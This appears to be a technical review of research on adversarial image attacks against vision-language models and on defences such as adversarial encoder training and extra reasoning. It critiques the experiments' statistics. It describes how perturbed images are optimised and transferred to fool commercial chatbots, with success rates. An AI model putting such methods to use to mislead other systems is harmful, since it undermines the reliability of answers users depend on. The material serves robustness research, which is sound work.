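Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reported a defence that only adds a sentence to the prompt, warning that the image could be adversarially perturbed. With this warning, the 7-billion-parameter model's caption score under APGD rose from 12.5 to 91.5. A string of random characters in place of the warning raised the score to 94.6, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on the warning's meaning.

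Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more closely to their inputs when the inputs are hard to relate to each other. A simpler explanation is that the attack had fitted the picture to the original prompt, so any change of wording made the attack less effective. When Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack, altered prompts helped the model with the undefended encoder only marginally. They helped the models with robust encoders more, which fits the view that text can supplement a robust encoder but can't replace one.

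McDonald and colleagues ran PGD afresh with each prompt in place, so their attack always fitted the wording in use.

### An instruction to ignore text in the picture

The white-box experiments used the same three versions of LLaVA-v1.5 as the Attack-Bard test: the original, FARE (with adversarial training at 2/255) and Delta2 (at 8/255). Under attack at 4/255, their average scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, so Delta2 should benefit most under McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis. These averages combine caption scores with percentages, so they can be used to rank the models but don't measure how often each was right.

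Their first experiment used a photograph of baseball players with a sentence written across it that insults the reader and refuses to answer. PGD altered the photograph within 16/255 for 300 steps to make the model write that sentence. In one condition, the prompt only asked for a description. In the other, it also told the model that text in the image would not influence its answer and that it should describe only the rest.

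In both conditions, the experimenters started the model's reply with a correct description of the players, and the attacker needed the model to continue with the insult. The table shows the attacker's loss, averaged over two runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. A higher loss means a more robust model.

| Model | Instruction | Loss near step 100 | Loss near step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | No | 6.4 (1.4) | 2.0 (2.6) |
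| LLaVA | Yes | 2.9 (0.8) | Attack succeeded |
| FARE | No | 7.5 (0.4) | 7.0 (0.5) |
| FARE | Yes | 9.3 (1.1) | 7.2 (0.3) |
| Delta2 | No | 13.5 (0.0) | 12.4 (0.0) |
| Delta2 | Yes | 21.2 (0.0) | 21.1 (0.0) |

Only Delta2 clearly gained from the instruction. The original LLaVA seems to have done worse with it, though two runs that vary this much aren't enough to confirm that. FARE's early gain had almost disappeared by step 300.

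When McDonald and colleagues removed the pre-filled description, the instruction had little effect on any of the models. They think the description helped because the model could satisfy the whole request by stopping after it, which made the attacker's sentence less likely. A control supports this explanation. With random tokens in place of the description, the instruction raised Delta2's loss at step 300 only from 11.3 to 12.3.

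A finished description is somewhat like a chain of thought that has already reached the right conclusion, so the result suggests that reasoning might protect a robust model that reaches that conclusion by itself. However, the experimenters wrote the description, whereas a deployed model has to generate its own first words from the attacked image. In the condition closest to that, the instruction had little effect.

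### Repeating the sentence that contains the answer

The second experiment comes closer to varying test-time compute. The prompt asks for a one-word answer, such as the shape of a football in a photograph, and the attacker uses PGD to try to make the model answer "Cube". The defender can add an instruction to trust the text over the image if they conflict, followed by K copies of a sentence saying that a round football sits in the grass. At K = 0, the prompt contains neither the instruction nor the sentence.

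McDonald and colleagues ran this in 12 settings, pairing each of four pictures (a red ball, a speed limit sign, an iPod and a sea urchin) with each of three properties (colour, shape and texture). The table gives the average number of PGD steps until the attack succeeded, with standard errors in brackets. The last row is the K = 5 average divided by the K = 0 average.

| Copies | LLaVA, 16/255 | FARE, 16/255 | LLaVA, 64/255 | FARE, 64/255 | Delta2, 64/255 |
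|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 5.7 (0.7) | 18.8 (6.8) | 6.2 (0.8) | 6.7 (1.1) | 25.4 (7.8) |
| K = 1 | 7.2 (0.7) | 24.7 (6.5) | 7.2 (0.7) | 8.0 (1.2) | 50.8 (9.8) |
| K = 3 | 7.6 (0.7) | 26.5 (7.1) | 7.6 (0.7) | 9.3 (1.4) | 57.5 (8.9) |
| K = 5 | 7.0 (0.6) | 27.2 (7.0) | 7.4 (0.8) | 9.2 (1.4) | 63.2 (8.4) |
| Ratio | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The table leaves out Delta2 at 16/255 because it withstood all 100 steps of the attack at every K. At 64/255, Delta2 gained 37.8 steps between K = 0 and K = 5, compared with 1.2 for LLaVA and 2.5 for FARE. Delta2 also had the largest percentage increase, so its higher starting count does not fully explain the larger gain.

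This does not clearly show that Delta2 benefits from more compute. Two-thirds of its gain, 25.4 steps, appears at K = 1, where the prompt first contains the instruction and the right answer, which gives the model new information. Only the remaining 12.4 steps come from repetition, and that difference has a standard error of about 13 if we treat the averages as independent. All the averages come from the same 12 settings, so comparing them setting by setting might give a clearer result.

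McDonald and colleagues also ran a version that differs only in calling the ball an "object" at the start of the prompt, with two runs per setting. Delta2 went from 13.8 steps at K = 0 to 39.7 at K = 1 and 61.1 at K = 5. Repetition therefore added 21.4 steps, a more convincing contribution than in the main experiment. FARE at 16/255 rose from 17.8 to 33.0 at K = 1, then stayed about level and ended at 31.3. At 64/255 the original LLaVA improved by a factor of 1.6 and FARE by only 1.1, the reverse of their order in the main experiment. Delta2 stands out in both versions, but the data don't show the gain rising steadily from the least robust model to the most robust.

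Some of the effect may come from the prompt simply being longer. In a control with one image and two runs, McDonald and colleagues replaced the sentence with random tokens. Delta2's count at 64/255 rose from 15.5 to between 18.0 and 37.5, depending on K, with no consistent trend. They correctly note that this increase is smaller and less regular than the one from the real sentence. It is still too large to ignore.

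A more basic limitation is that the repeated sentence contains the answer, so the model could reply correctly without looking at the picture. A defender who already had a trustworthy description of the ball would have no reason to ask. The model also still answers in one word, so the extra computation gives it no room to reason. McDonald and colleagues describe the method as a naive way of scaling compute. The experiment shows that a robust encoder lets a model weigh text against an attacked picture, which reasoning would also require, but it doesn't measure how much a chain of thought would add.

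### Runs that never succeeded

In the second version, the average for Delta2 at 16/255 with K = 0 was 98.6, with a standard error of 1.4. These values suggest how McDonald and colleagues included runs that failed within 100 steps in their averages.

Suppose there were n runs, one succeeded at step s, and all the others went into the average as 100. Then

$$\text{mean} = 100 - \frac{100 - s}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{100 - s}{n}$$

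The researchers very probably entered failures as 100, though they don't say so. If one run succeeded and the rest were entered as 100, the standard error would equal the distance between the mean and 100, and here both are 1.4. With 24 runs, the one success would have come at about step 66. If the average covered only successful runs, they would all have had to succeed in the last few steps.

This treatment makes Delta2's averages at 64/255 too low wherever some runs failed. If more runs failed at K = 5 than at K = 0, the table understates the true benefit, so the treatment probably biases the results against the paper's claim. It also means that a levelling-off at high K may only reflect the 100-step limit.

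The step counts behind these averages vary widely. FARE's standard error of 6.8 at 16/255 implies a standard deviation of about 24 steps between settings, which is larger than its average of 18.8. Most of the 12 attacks must have succeeded quickly while one or two took very long, so FARE's gain of 8.4 steps could depend on a couple of images.

### A step size larger than the bound

These experiments used a PGD step size of 0.1. If both the step size and ε are measured on a colour scale from 0 to 1, each step is 25.5/255, which is larger than the bound of 16/255. For comparison, Mei and colleagues used steps of 1/255 within a bound of 4/255.

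With a step this large, the first update pushes every colour value 25.5 levels up or down, and the projection cuts the change back to 16. If the next step goes the other way, the value lands 9.5 levels on the opposite side of the original. After every update, the value is either 16 or 9.5 levels above or below the original. The attacker therefore has four possible settings for each colour value, instead of the 33 whole-number levels that the bound allows, and can't make fine adjustments near the end.

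The step may be measured on a different scale, however. Software for CLIP normally subtracts an average from each colour value and divides by about 0.27. On that scale, a step of 0.1 is about 7/255, which would be large but workable. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which scale the code uses.

The attack broke LLaVA in about six steps, even though the steps were coarse. It failed against Delta2 at 16/255, but a finer search might have succeeded. The attack also tested only one kind of goal, making the model output a particular wrong word. Malik and colleagues found that their robust models largely resisted targeted attacks at 8/255 even after 10,000 steps, yet an untargeted attack at the same bound cut one model's caption score from 96.1 to 41.6. Delta2 might likewise not output "Cube" but still give some other wrong answer.

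The step size also makes the effect of ε harder to interpret. In the second version, five copies of the sentence raised the number of steps the attack needed against FARE from 63.0 to 86.3 at 8/255, from 17.8 to 31.3 at 16/255, and only from 8.3 to 9.2 at 64/255. McDonald and colleagues take this as evidence that compute helps when attacked pictures stay close to those the model saw in training. They may be right, but at 64/255 the attack needs fewer than ten large steps, so any benefit would be hard to detect in the step count. A smaller step size, set to the same fraction of ε at each bound, would make the three results easier to compare.

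### When the ball becomes a cube

Successful attacks looked different on different models. On the original LLaVA, PGD covered the photograph with what looks like noise, and the ball stayed round. On Delta2 at 64/255, it gave the ball flat faces and edges. When the prompt included the instruction, the attack took longer and the result looked even more like a cube. McDonald and colleagues take this as a sign that Delta2 needs real visual evidence before it changes its answer.

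It also means that "cube" may be a correct answer at K = 0, where the prompt is only a question about the shape in the image. If people who see the altered picture also say "cube", the model has described it correctly, and the attacker has changed the picture without exposing a fault in the model. At K = 1 and above, the prompt includes an instruction to defer to the text, which describes the ball as round, so answering "cube" disobeys the instruction and is wrong whatever the picture shows.

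Four of the 12 settings involve colour, which has the same problem in a simpler form. At 64/255, an attacker can shift a whole surface from a red of (200, 40, 40) to (255, 104, 0), which is orange. A model that reports this visible change is answering correctly. In one published example, the attacker wanted the model to call a red ball gold.

Delta2's step counts at 64/255 therefore combine the steps needed to fool the model with the steps needed to redraw the object. An evaluator could separate the two with the human check that wide bounds require, by showing viewers each successful image without the text. If people still call the image a round ball, the model has made an error at every K. For the other images, the score at K = 0 should not count as an attack success, and the score at higher K should be reported separately as a failure to follow the instruction.

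## Testing deployed models with images made on other models

White-box attacks need a model's weights, and the companies behind most widely used models keep theirs secret. Outsiders can still send images to these models and read the replies. Some attacks estimate the gradient from the replies alone, but that takes a great many queries. Most tests of closed models therefore use transfer attacks, in which the images are optimised on open substitute models. Such tests cover the products people use, but the results depend heavily on how good the attack images are.

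### Why a picture made on three encoders can fool a fourth

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, using three open image encoders as substitutes. For each photograph x, they looked for a perturbation that moved the output of all three encoders as far as possible from its original position:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{3} \big\| f_i(x+\delta) - f_i(x) \big\|^2$$

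Here f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the vector that encoder i produces for the photograph. With a single encoder, the optimiser can exploit peculiarities that no other encoder shares. Summing over three encoders favours changes that disturb all of them, and these are more likely to disturb a fourth. In a small test of 20 photographs, images made on one encoder fooled Bard at most 5% of the time, compared with 10–15% for images made on two and 20% (four photographs) for images made on all three.

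Dong and colleagues also optimised images through complete open VLMs to produce a chosen false description. This attack succeeded against Bard 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the encoder attack. They suggest that image encoders resemble each other more than language models do.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for this resemblance inside the networks. They ran 1,000 captioned photographs through substitute encoders and two open target VLMs, and measured how closely the networks matched in which photographs they represented as similar. Some of the closest matches between a substitute and a target were in late layers before the final one, whereas most earlier attacks had used only the final layer.

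A tester cannot judge a transfer attack by its loss on the substitutes, because a closer fit to them does not guarantee better transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared several ways of making an attacked picture resemble a target picture. Matching the two whole pictures gave the closest resemblance on the substitutes but the lowest success rate on commercial models. Matching random crops of the attacked picture transferred far better.

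### Attack-Bard and ImageNet-A

Attack-Bard, the image set from the work on Bard, contains 200 photographs perturbed within 16/255 and their clean originals. Dong and colleagues optimised the images on other models, not on Bard. They measured their main success rates on 100 images in September and October 2023. They counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, so mistakes about colour, background or the number of objects did not count.

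| Chatbot | Main object wrong, clean images | Main object wrong, attacked images | Refused to describe attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat | 2% | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot | 4% | 86% | 0% |

Refusals affect the comparison between chatbots. Bing Chat described 26% of all the pictures wrongly and Bard 22%, but Bing Chat described only 70 of the 100. Among the pictures each chatbot described, the error rates were 37% for Bing Chat and 23% for Bard. A refusal is a successful defence if the attacker wants a false description, but not if the attacker wants to stop the chatbot from describing a harmless picture.

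The encoder attack uses no prompt, and images that fooled Bard when it was asked to describe them also fooled it when the request was reworded. An evaluator can therefore reuse the same images at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues used Attack-Bard alongside ImageNet-A, which has a similar purpose. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that its creators selected because image classifiers tend to get them wrong. The photographs are not perturbed, so there is no ε and no clean counterpart for each one. If a model does better on them after longer reasoning, it has become better at recognising difficult photographs, but this is not evidence that it resists bounded attacks.

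### The result for o1

Zaremba and colleagues tested a multimodal version of o1 on ImageNet-A, Attack-Bard and the clean originals of the Attack-Bard images. They gave the model the class labels in the prompt and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Accuracy generally rose with compute on all three sets. They plotted the results without giving percentages in the text, but McDonald and colleagues put the attack success rate on Attack-Bard at 46%, falling to 39% at the highest level of compute shown, which means accuracy rose from 54% to 61%.

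Any wrong label counts as a success, so some of these successes are mistakes the model would also make on the clean image. Accuracy on clean images rose too, so the seven points may only reflect better image recognition in general, as FARE's gain did in the LLaVA tests. Checking this would require o1's clean accuracy at the same two levels of compute.

The prompt is also unknown, because Zaremba and colleagues say they used special prompting in the image experiments but did not publish it. McDonald and colleagues describe it as focusing the model on robustness, and they had to leave it out of their own tests on Attack-Bard. If the prompt warned o1 about altered pictures, longer reasoning may have helped by giving the model more chance to apply the warning. The same increase in reasoning might help less if the user gives no warning.

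The attacker's effort did not vary, since all the images came from the same 2023 attack, which nobody had adapted to o1. The result therefore can't show whether a stronger attack would cancel the benefit.

### How certain is a fall of seven points?

Suppose that o1 gave one answer per image at each level of compute. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is

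$$0.46 - 0.39 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.39 \times 0.61}{200}} = 0.07 \pm 0.097$$

The true change could then be anywhere from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of about 3. But both levels used the same 200 pictures, so the answers are not independent, and a paired test would be more informative.

With whole images, the attack succeeded on 92 images at the lower level and 78 at the higher one, a difference of 14. McNemar's test also depends on how many outcomes changed in each direction. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level if no more than 50 outcomes changed in total (32 from success to failure and 18 the other way). When the original LLaVA model started using a chain of thought, about 41 of its 200 answers changed between right and wrong. If o1's answers changed about as often, the fall would be just significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. But LLaVA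 is a much weaker model, and determining whether the fall is significant would require o1's answers to each image.

Sampling several answers per image could narrow the interval much further. Zaremba and colleagues say they generally took multiple samples per prompt, but they don't give the number for images. In an invented example, the attack always succeeds on 50 images and never succeeds on 80. On the remaining 70, its chance of success falls from 60% to 40% when the model reasons for longer. The overall rates are the same as before, 46% and 39%. The paired interval is about ±6 points with one answer per image, and shrinks to a little over ±1 point with very many, because only the differences between images remain.

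At the highest level of compute, the 95% interval around the 39% rate runs from about 32% to 46% even with one answer per picture, so the errors clearly had not fallen close to zero. The data give weak evidence that more reasoning made o1 more accurate on these images, and no good evidence that it made the model less sensitive to the perturbation.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning versions under a stronger attack

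Li and colleagues' crop-matching method, M-Attack, is a targeted attack that tries to make a model describe a chosen second picture instead of the one it was given. At 16/255 it succeeded against GPT-4o 95% of the time. The method used to make Attack-Bard succeeded 9% of the time when run as a targeted attack within the same bound. Attack-Bard is therefore a weak test by the standards of two years later.

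They tested three pairs of models, each on 100 pictures. To score an attack, they had the model caption both the attacked picture and the target, and another language model rated how similar the captions were. A similarity above 0.3 counted as success. They also wrote several keywords for each target and counted how many the model mentioned. The table gives the percentage of pictures that met each standard.

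| Model | Caption similar to the target | Half the keywords | All the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 54 | 13 |
| o1 | 94 | 67 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 53 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81 | 59 | 17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 16 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 35 | 20 | 6 |

The two models in each pair differ by at most three points in caption similarity. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the models reason only in text and each pair has similar vision components. If so, both models in a pair start from the same corrupted vectors.

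The attack had higher keyword scores against the reasoning version in every pair. Reasoning may have led the models to work out more details of the false scene, or they may just have written longer descriptions that mentioned more keywords. The largest gap was 13 points, between GPT-4o and o1, and its unpaired interval just includes zero.

The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than the amount of reasoning. Describing a picture also requires little reasoning, so a benefit might appear only on harder questions. And when an attack succeeds 95% of the time, a modest improvement in robustness may not show up in the success rate. The same attack succeeded against GPT-4o 26% of the time at 4/255 and 82% at 8/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 4, 8 and 16/255 were 1%, 5% and 29%. A better comparison of reasoning levels would use, for each model, a bound at which the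 attack succeeds about half the time.

Nie and colleagues report that raising a model's reasoning effort does not reliably defend against their attack, O-Attack, and can make it more effective. Zaremba and colleagues, by contrast, found that many text attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded much less often as test-time compute increased.

### Transfer rates on the models of 2026

Newer models remain vulnerable to images made on other models, and attacks have improved quickly. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, which averages the gradients from many crops at each step because the gradient from a single crop is very noisy. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) introduced another attack, IAU-FOA,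 and tested it on 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. The table compares the new attacks with earlier ones on the same models.

| New attack | Target | Earlier attack | New attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack, 40% | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack, 85% | 97% |
| O-Attack | Average of ten commercial models | M-Attack, 36.2% | 77.1% |
| IAU-FOA | Average of five commercial models | MPCAttack, 45.2% | 66.7% |

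*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

The choice of attack usually matters more in these studies than the level of reasoning did in the tests above. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the better of two strong earlier attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, while IAU-FOA succeeded 55.7% of the time on the same pairs of pictures. An evaluator with only the earlier attacks would have measured less than half that success rate and overestimated the model's robustness. By comparison, more reasoning raised accuracy on the attacked Attack-Bard images by 7 points for o1 and by 6.5 to 11 points for the three LLaVA models.

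Newer models are not consistently harder to fool either. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on the much newer GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from two papers, so the comparison holds only if both used the same perturbation bound and scoring. The rates in the table don't show whether reasoning helped, because that requires testing the same model at different reasoning levels.

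### Why the success rates can't go on one scale

Two of the tests above were on versions of o1, both with an ε of 16/255. The attack success rate was 39–46% in the test by Zaremba and colleagues and 94% in the one by Li and colleagues, but the tests differed in the attack, goal, task and scoring.

The same attacked image can count as a success or a failure, depending on the test. For example, an attacker might perturb a photograph of a panda so that a model will identify it as a street market. The model describes a blurry crowd with something black and white in the middle. The attack succeeds by the standard used for Bard, because the model gets the main object wrong. If the model has to choose from a list of labels, it might still pick "giant panda", and the attack fails. The caption may be similar enough to a market scene to pass a threshold of 0.3, yet fail a keyword test because it mentions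 only one of the attacker's four keywords.

The two scores differ just as much in real results. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that M-Attack fooled an open model 73.3% of the time but reached the chosen target only 23.1% of the time. Failed targeted attacks also often damage the answer. When Li and colleagues examined failures of the Attack-Bard method against Gemini 2.0, 75% of the replies were vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract". A targeted score counts all of these as failed attacks, even though the user did not get a useful description.

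The task can affect an attack's success rate even when the attacker's goal is fixed. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024), an attack optimised with a single prompt made the open model Flamingo produce the attacker's text for 39% of specific questions about a picture, 21% of classification prompts and 5% of captioning prompts. This may be because a caption normally describes the whole scene, while a question can be answered in a word or two. However, a stronger attack on another open model, BLIP-2, had similar success rates of 82–90% on all of these tasks, so there is no fixed way to convert a success rate on one task into a rate on another.

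### A more informative transfer test

A test of reasoning should use the same recent, strong attack images and their clean originals at every effort level. The evaluator should publish the full prompt and report wrong answers, answers that match the attacker's target, and refusals separately. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 46% to 39% would require about 780 images at each level if the two sets of answers were independent. If both levels use the same images and answers change about as often as in the invented example, fewer than 300 are enough, even with one answer per image.

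Developers are in the best position to run this test because they can control the reasoning budget precisely and attack their own image encoders directly. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests, would be a natural place to publish the results. We have not yet checked whether any system card from 2026 includes a test of bounded image perturbations at several levels of reasoning.

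## Training the image encoder against attacks before adding reasoning

A developer who wants a VLM to withstand altered images can have it reason longer on every query or adversarially train its image encoder once. McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps much more after such training. In their tests on Attack-Bard, the original LLaVA classified 44.5% of the attacked images correctly with a chain of thought, while a version with a briefly trained encoder reached 56.0% without one. But the trained encoder also lowered accuracy on clean images, and it is not certain that reasoning helps more once the encoder is robust.

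### FARE: keeping attacked images near their old embeddings

LLaVA's language model learned to interpret the vectors that the original CLIP encoder produces. If adversarial training changes those vectors too much, the developer has to retrain the rest of the model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid this with a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). It minimises the following loss over many images:

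$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \big\|^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained, φ<sub>org</sub> is a frozen copy of the original, x is a clean image and z is an altered version of it. PGD searches for the z whose vector under φ is farthest from the vector of x under φ<sub>org</sub>, and training then adjusts φ to reduce that distance. Since z can also be x itself, a low loss keeps the vectors of clean images close to their original ones too. The developer can then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

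An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trained the encoder to match attacked images with the names of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. This distorted the vectors of images outside those classes. With encoders trained at 2/255, LLaVA's captioning score on clean COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 98.4 for TeCoA but only to 109.9 for FARE.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE with only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, making two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image. They computed the loss only on CLIP's summary vector, although LLaVA uses the vectors for the individual squares of the picture. Including all the vectors in the loss took more memory and didn't improve the results.

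The loss of clean accuracy varies by task. On questions about text in photographs, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 31.9% after training at 2/255 and to 27.6% after training at 4/255. On science questions with pictures, which need more reasoning, it fell only from 64.5% to 63.4% and 62.3%, respectively. The largest loss was on satellite images, where CLIP's accuracy as a classifier fell from 62.6% to 25.4% even at 2/255. A developer whose users upload pictures unlike those in ImageNet should measure the loss on those pictures.

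### Delta2: attacking the model throughout its training

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attribute such losses to overfitting, since FARE's training images are few and not very varied. They trained an encoder from scratch on captioned pictures from the web and attacked the pictures throughout. CLIP-style training rewards the encoder for matching each picture in a batch with its own caption, and the attack tries to make it choose the wrong caption. With L<sub>match</sub> for the matching loss and θ<sub>E</sub> for the encoder's weights, the first stage is

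$$\min_{\theta_E} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{match}}(x + \delta, \, \text{captions})$$

They then connected the encoder to a language model and attacked the pictures again while LLaVA learned to answer questions. In this second stage, the attacker tries to make the model mispredict the next token of the correct answer y:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x + \delta, \, y_{<t})$$

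The first stage processed about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, compared with about 2.6 million for FARE. It took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. The second stage took a day and a half on 32 graphics processors.

Wang and colleagues compared the results on captions (CIDEr score) and on VQAv2 questions (accuracy in per cent).

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
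|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP encoder | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE at 4/255 | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 20.7 |
| First stage only | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 41.1 |
| Both stages (Delta2) | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 52.4 |

The first stage does not appear to reduce accuracy on clean images, but its encoder is larger than CLIP, takes higher-resolution images (336 pixels across instead of 224) and was trained on different data. Wang and colleagues report that an original LLaVA that also takes 336-pixel images answered 76.6% of VQAv2 questions correctly on clean images, compared with 75.9% after the first stage and 69.4% after both. Most of Delta2's loss of clean accuracy therefore comes from the second stage, although the larger encoder may still hide some of the loss from the first.

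The second stage works only on an encoder that is already robust. When Wang and colleagues tried it on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, training collapsed. Malik and colleagues saw a similar failure, in which the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and performance under their strongest attack fell to zero. With a robust encoder the same size as CLIP, the same kind of training raised accuracy on questions under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered it by 2.5 points on clean images. Wang and colleagues kept training the encoder at this stage, at a low learning rate, but Malik and colleagues found that doing so reduced robustness.

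### Why a robust model might gain more from reasoning

McDonald and colleagues call their proposal the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). The argument has four steps:

1. Extra compute makes a model more robust by helping it apply a security specification.
2. The model can apply a specification to an attacked image only if its internal representation of the image is still usable.
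3. Training on similar attacks keeps the representation usable, because the attacked image then consists of components that the model has learned to handle.
4. The same extra compute therefore adds more robustness to a model that has had this training.

The third step relies on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Delta2 was trained on perturbed images and has learned to follow instructions, so it might follow a defensive instruction about a perturbed image even if the two never appeared together in training. The perturbation itself would be unfamiliar to the original LLaVA.

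Step 4 requires reasoning to improve the scores of robust models more than those of other models. If reasoning added ten points to every model, the robust ones would still score highest, but the hypothesis would be wrong.

The first two steps have some independent support. Wu and Xiang's text experiments showed clear gains when the prompt included a specification and little gain otherwise. Malik and colleagues found that an attack moved the undefended encoder's vectors far from their clean positions but hardly moved a robust encoder's vectors.

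The third step is harder to test because McDonald and colleagues give no measure of how similar two attacks are. They treat images perturbed within 16/255 as close enough to FARE's training bound of 2/255 for extra compute to help, and white-box attacks at 64/255 as too far. Without a measure fixed in advance, almost any result could fit this step.

### Chain of thought on five open models

McDonald and colleagues ran the Attack-Bard test on the three versions of LLaVA and on two much larger models with no adversarial training, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B. They limited the chain of thought to 500 tokens. Each table cell gives the figure without and then with the chain of thought, and the gap is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy.

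| Model | Labels to choose from | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 30 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 31.5 → 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 30 | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 5.5 → 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 30 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 0.0 → −0.5 |
| Llama 90B | 1,000 | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 | 36.5 → 41.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 1,000 | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 | 44.0 → 49.5 |

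For all three undefended models, the chain of thought helped more on clean images than on attacked ones, so the gap between the two grew by 4.5 to 6 points. For the two trained models, it helped about equally on both. The original LLaVA and the two large models did not gain significantly on attacked images at the 0.01 threshold.

Comparing the three LLaVA versions could not show whether their gains differ, but comparing all five models gives a somewhat stronger test. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of 10.25 points for the two trained models and 4 points for the other three. If we treat the models as independent and infer the number of changed answers from the published p-values, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just under 1 point to about 12. The gains probably differ, but the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

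That comparison depends on Llama and Qwen, which had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30. Suppose an attack blurs an image of an American coot until a model can tell only that it's a dark water bird. With 29 random alternatives, "American coot" may be the only water bird on the list, but with all 1,000 labels the model also has to rule out several similar birds. The longer list could make the attack look more damaging and reasoning less useful. McDonald and colleagues used it to make the large models' clean accuracy similar to LLaVA's, but similar clean accuracy doesn't make the two tasks equally sensitive to lost detail. Running all five models on both lists would show whether the list length affects the comparison.

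### Gains without a security specification

These prompts did not mention attacks. McDonald and colleagues assume that during training the model learned an implicit specification to disregard small perturbations. But the chain of thought only described the picture, and describing a picture can improve classification without any such specification.

A simpler explanation is that an attack ruins some pictures for a given model and leaves the rest readable. Let s be the readable share, and suppose that reasoning helps on readable pictures exactly as it does on clean ones and does nothing for the others. If reasoning raises clean accuracy from A<sub>0</sub> to A<sub>1</sub>, then

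$$\text{attacked accuracy} = s A_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{gain on attacked images} = s \, (A_1 - A_0)$$

We can estimate s from the runs without a chain of thought, as attacked accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and then predict the gain.

| Model | Estimated readable share | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 55% | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 91% | 8.7 | 9.5 |
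| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 100% | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama 90B | 43% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 23% | 2.4 | 5.0 |

The largest error is 2.6 points, or about five pictures. The formula predicts that the trained models gain 5.8 points more on average than the others, close to the actual 6.25. It reproduces the pattern that RICH was meant to explain using only the idea that adversarial training preserves the representation, without the security specification.

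The practical implications for a developer are similar under both explanations, since reasoning helps more on attacked images when the encoder is robust. The explanations differ on how much reasoning can help. If it only improves recognition of readable pictures, it can't recover what the attack destroyed, and some gap will remain at any level of compute. If it helps the model resist the attack, the gap should shrink. None of the five gaps shrank by more than half a point, which is one picture.

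Attack-Bard's images are also weak attacks on the trained models. Before reasoning, Delta2 scored the same on attacked and clean images, so its 11-point gain on attacked images essentially remeasures its gain on clean ones. FARE lost only 5.5 points, even though the perturbation bound was eight times the one it trained on.

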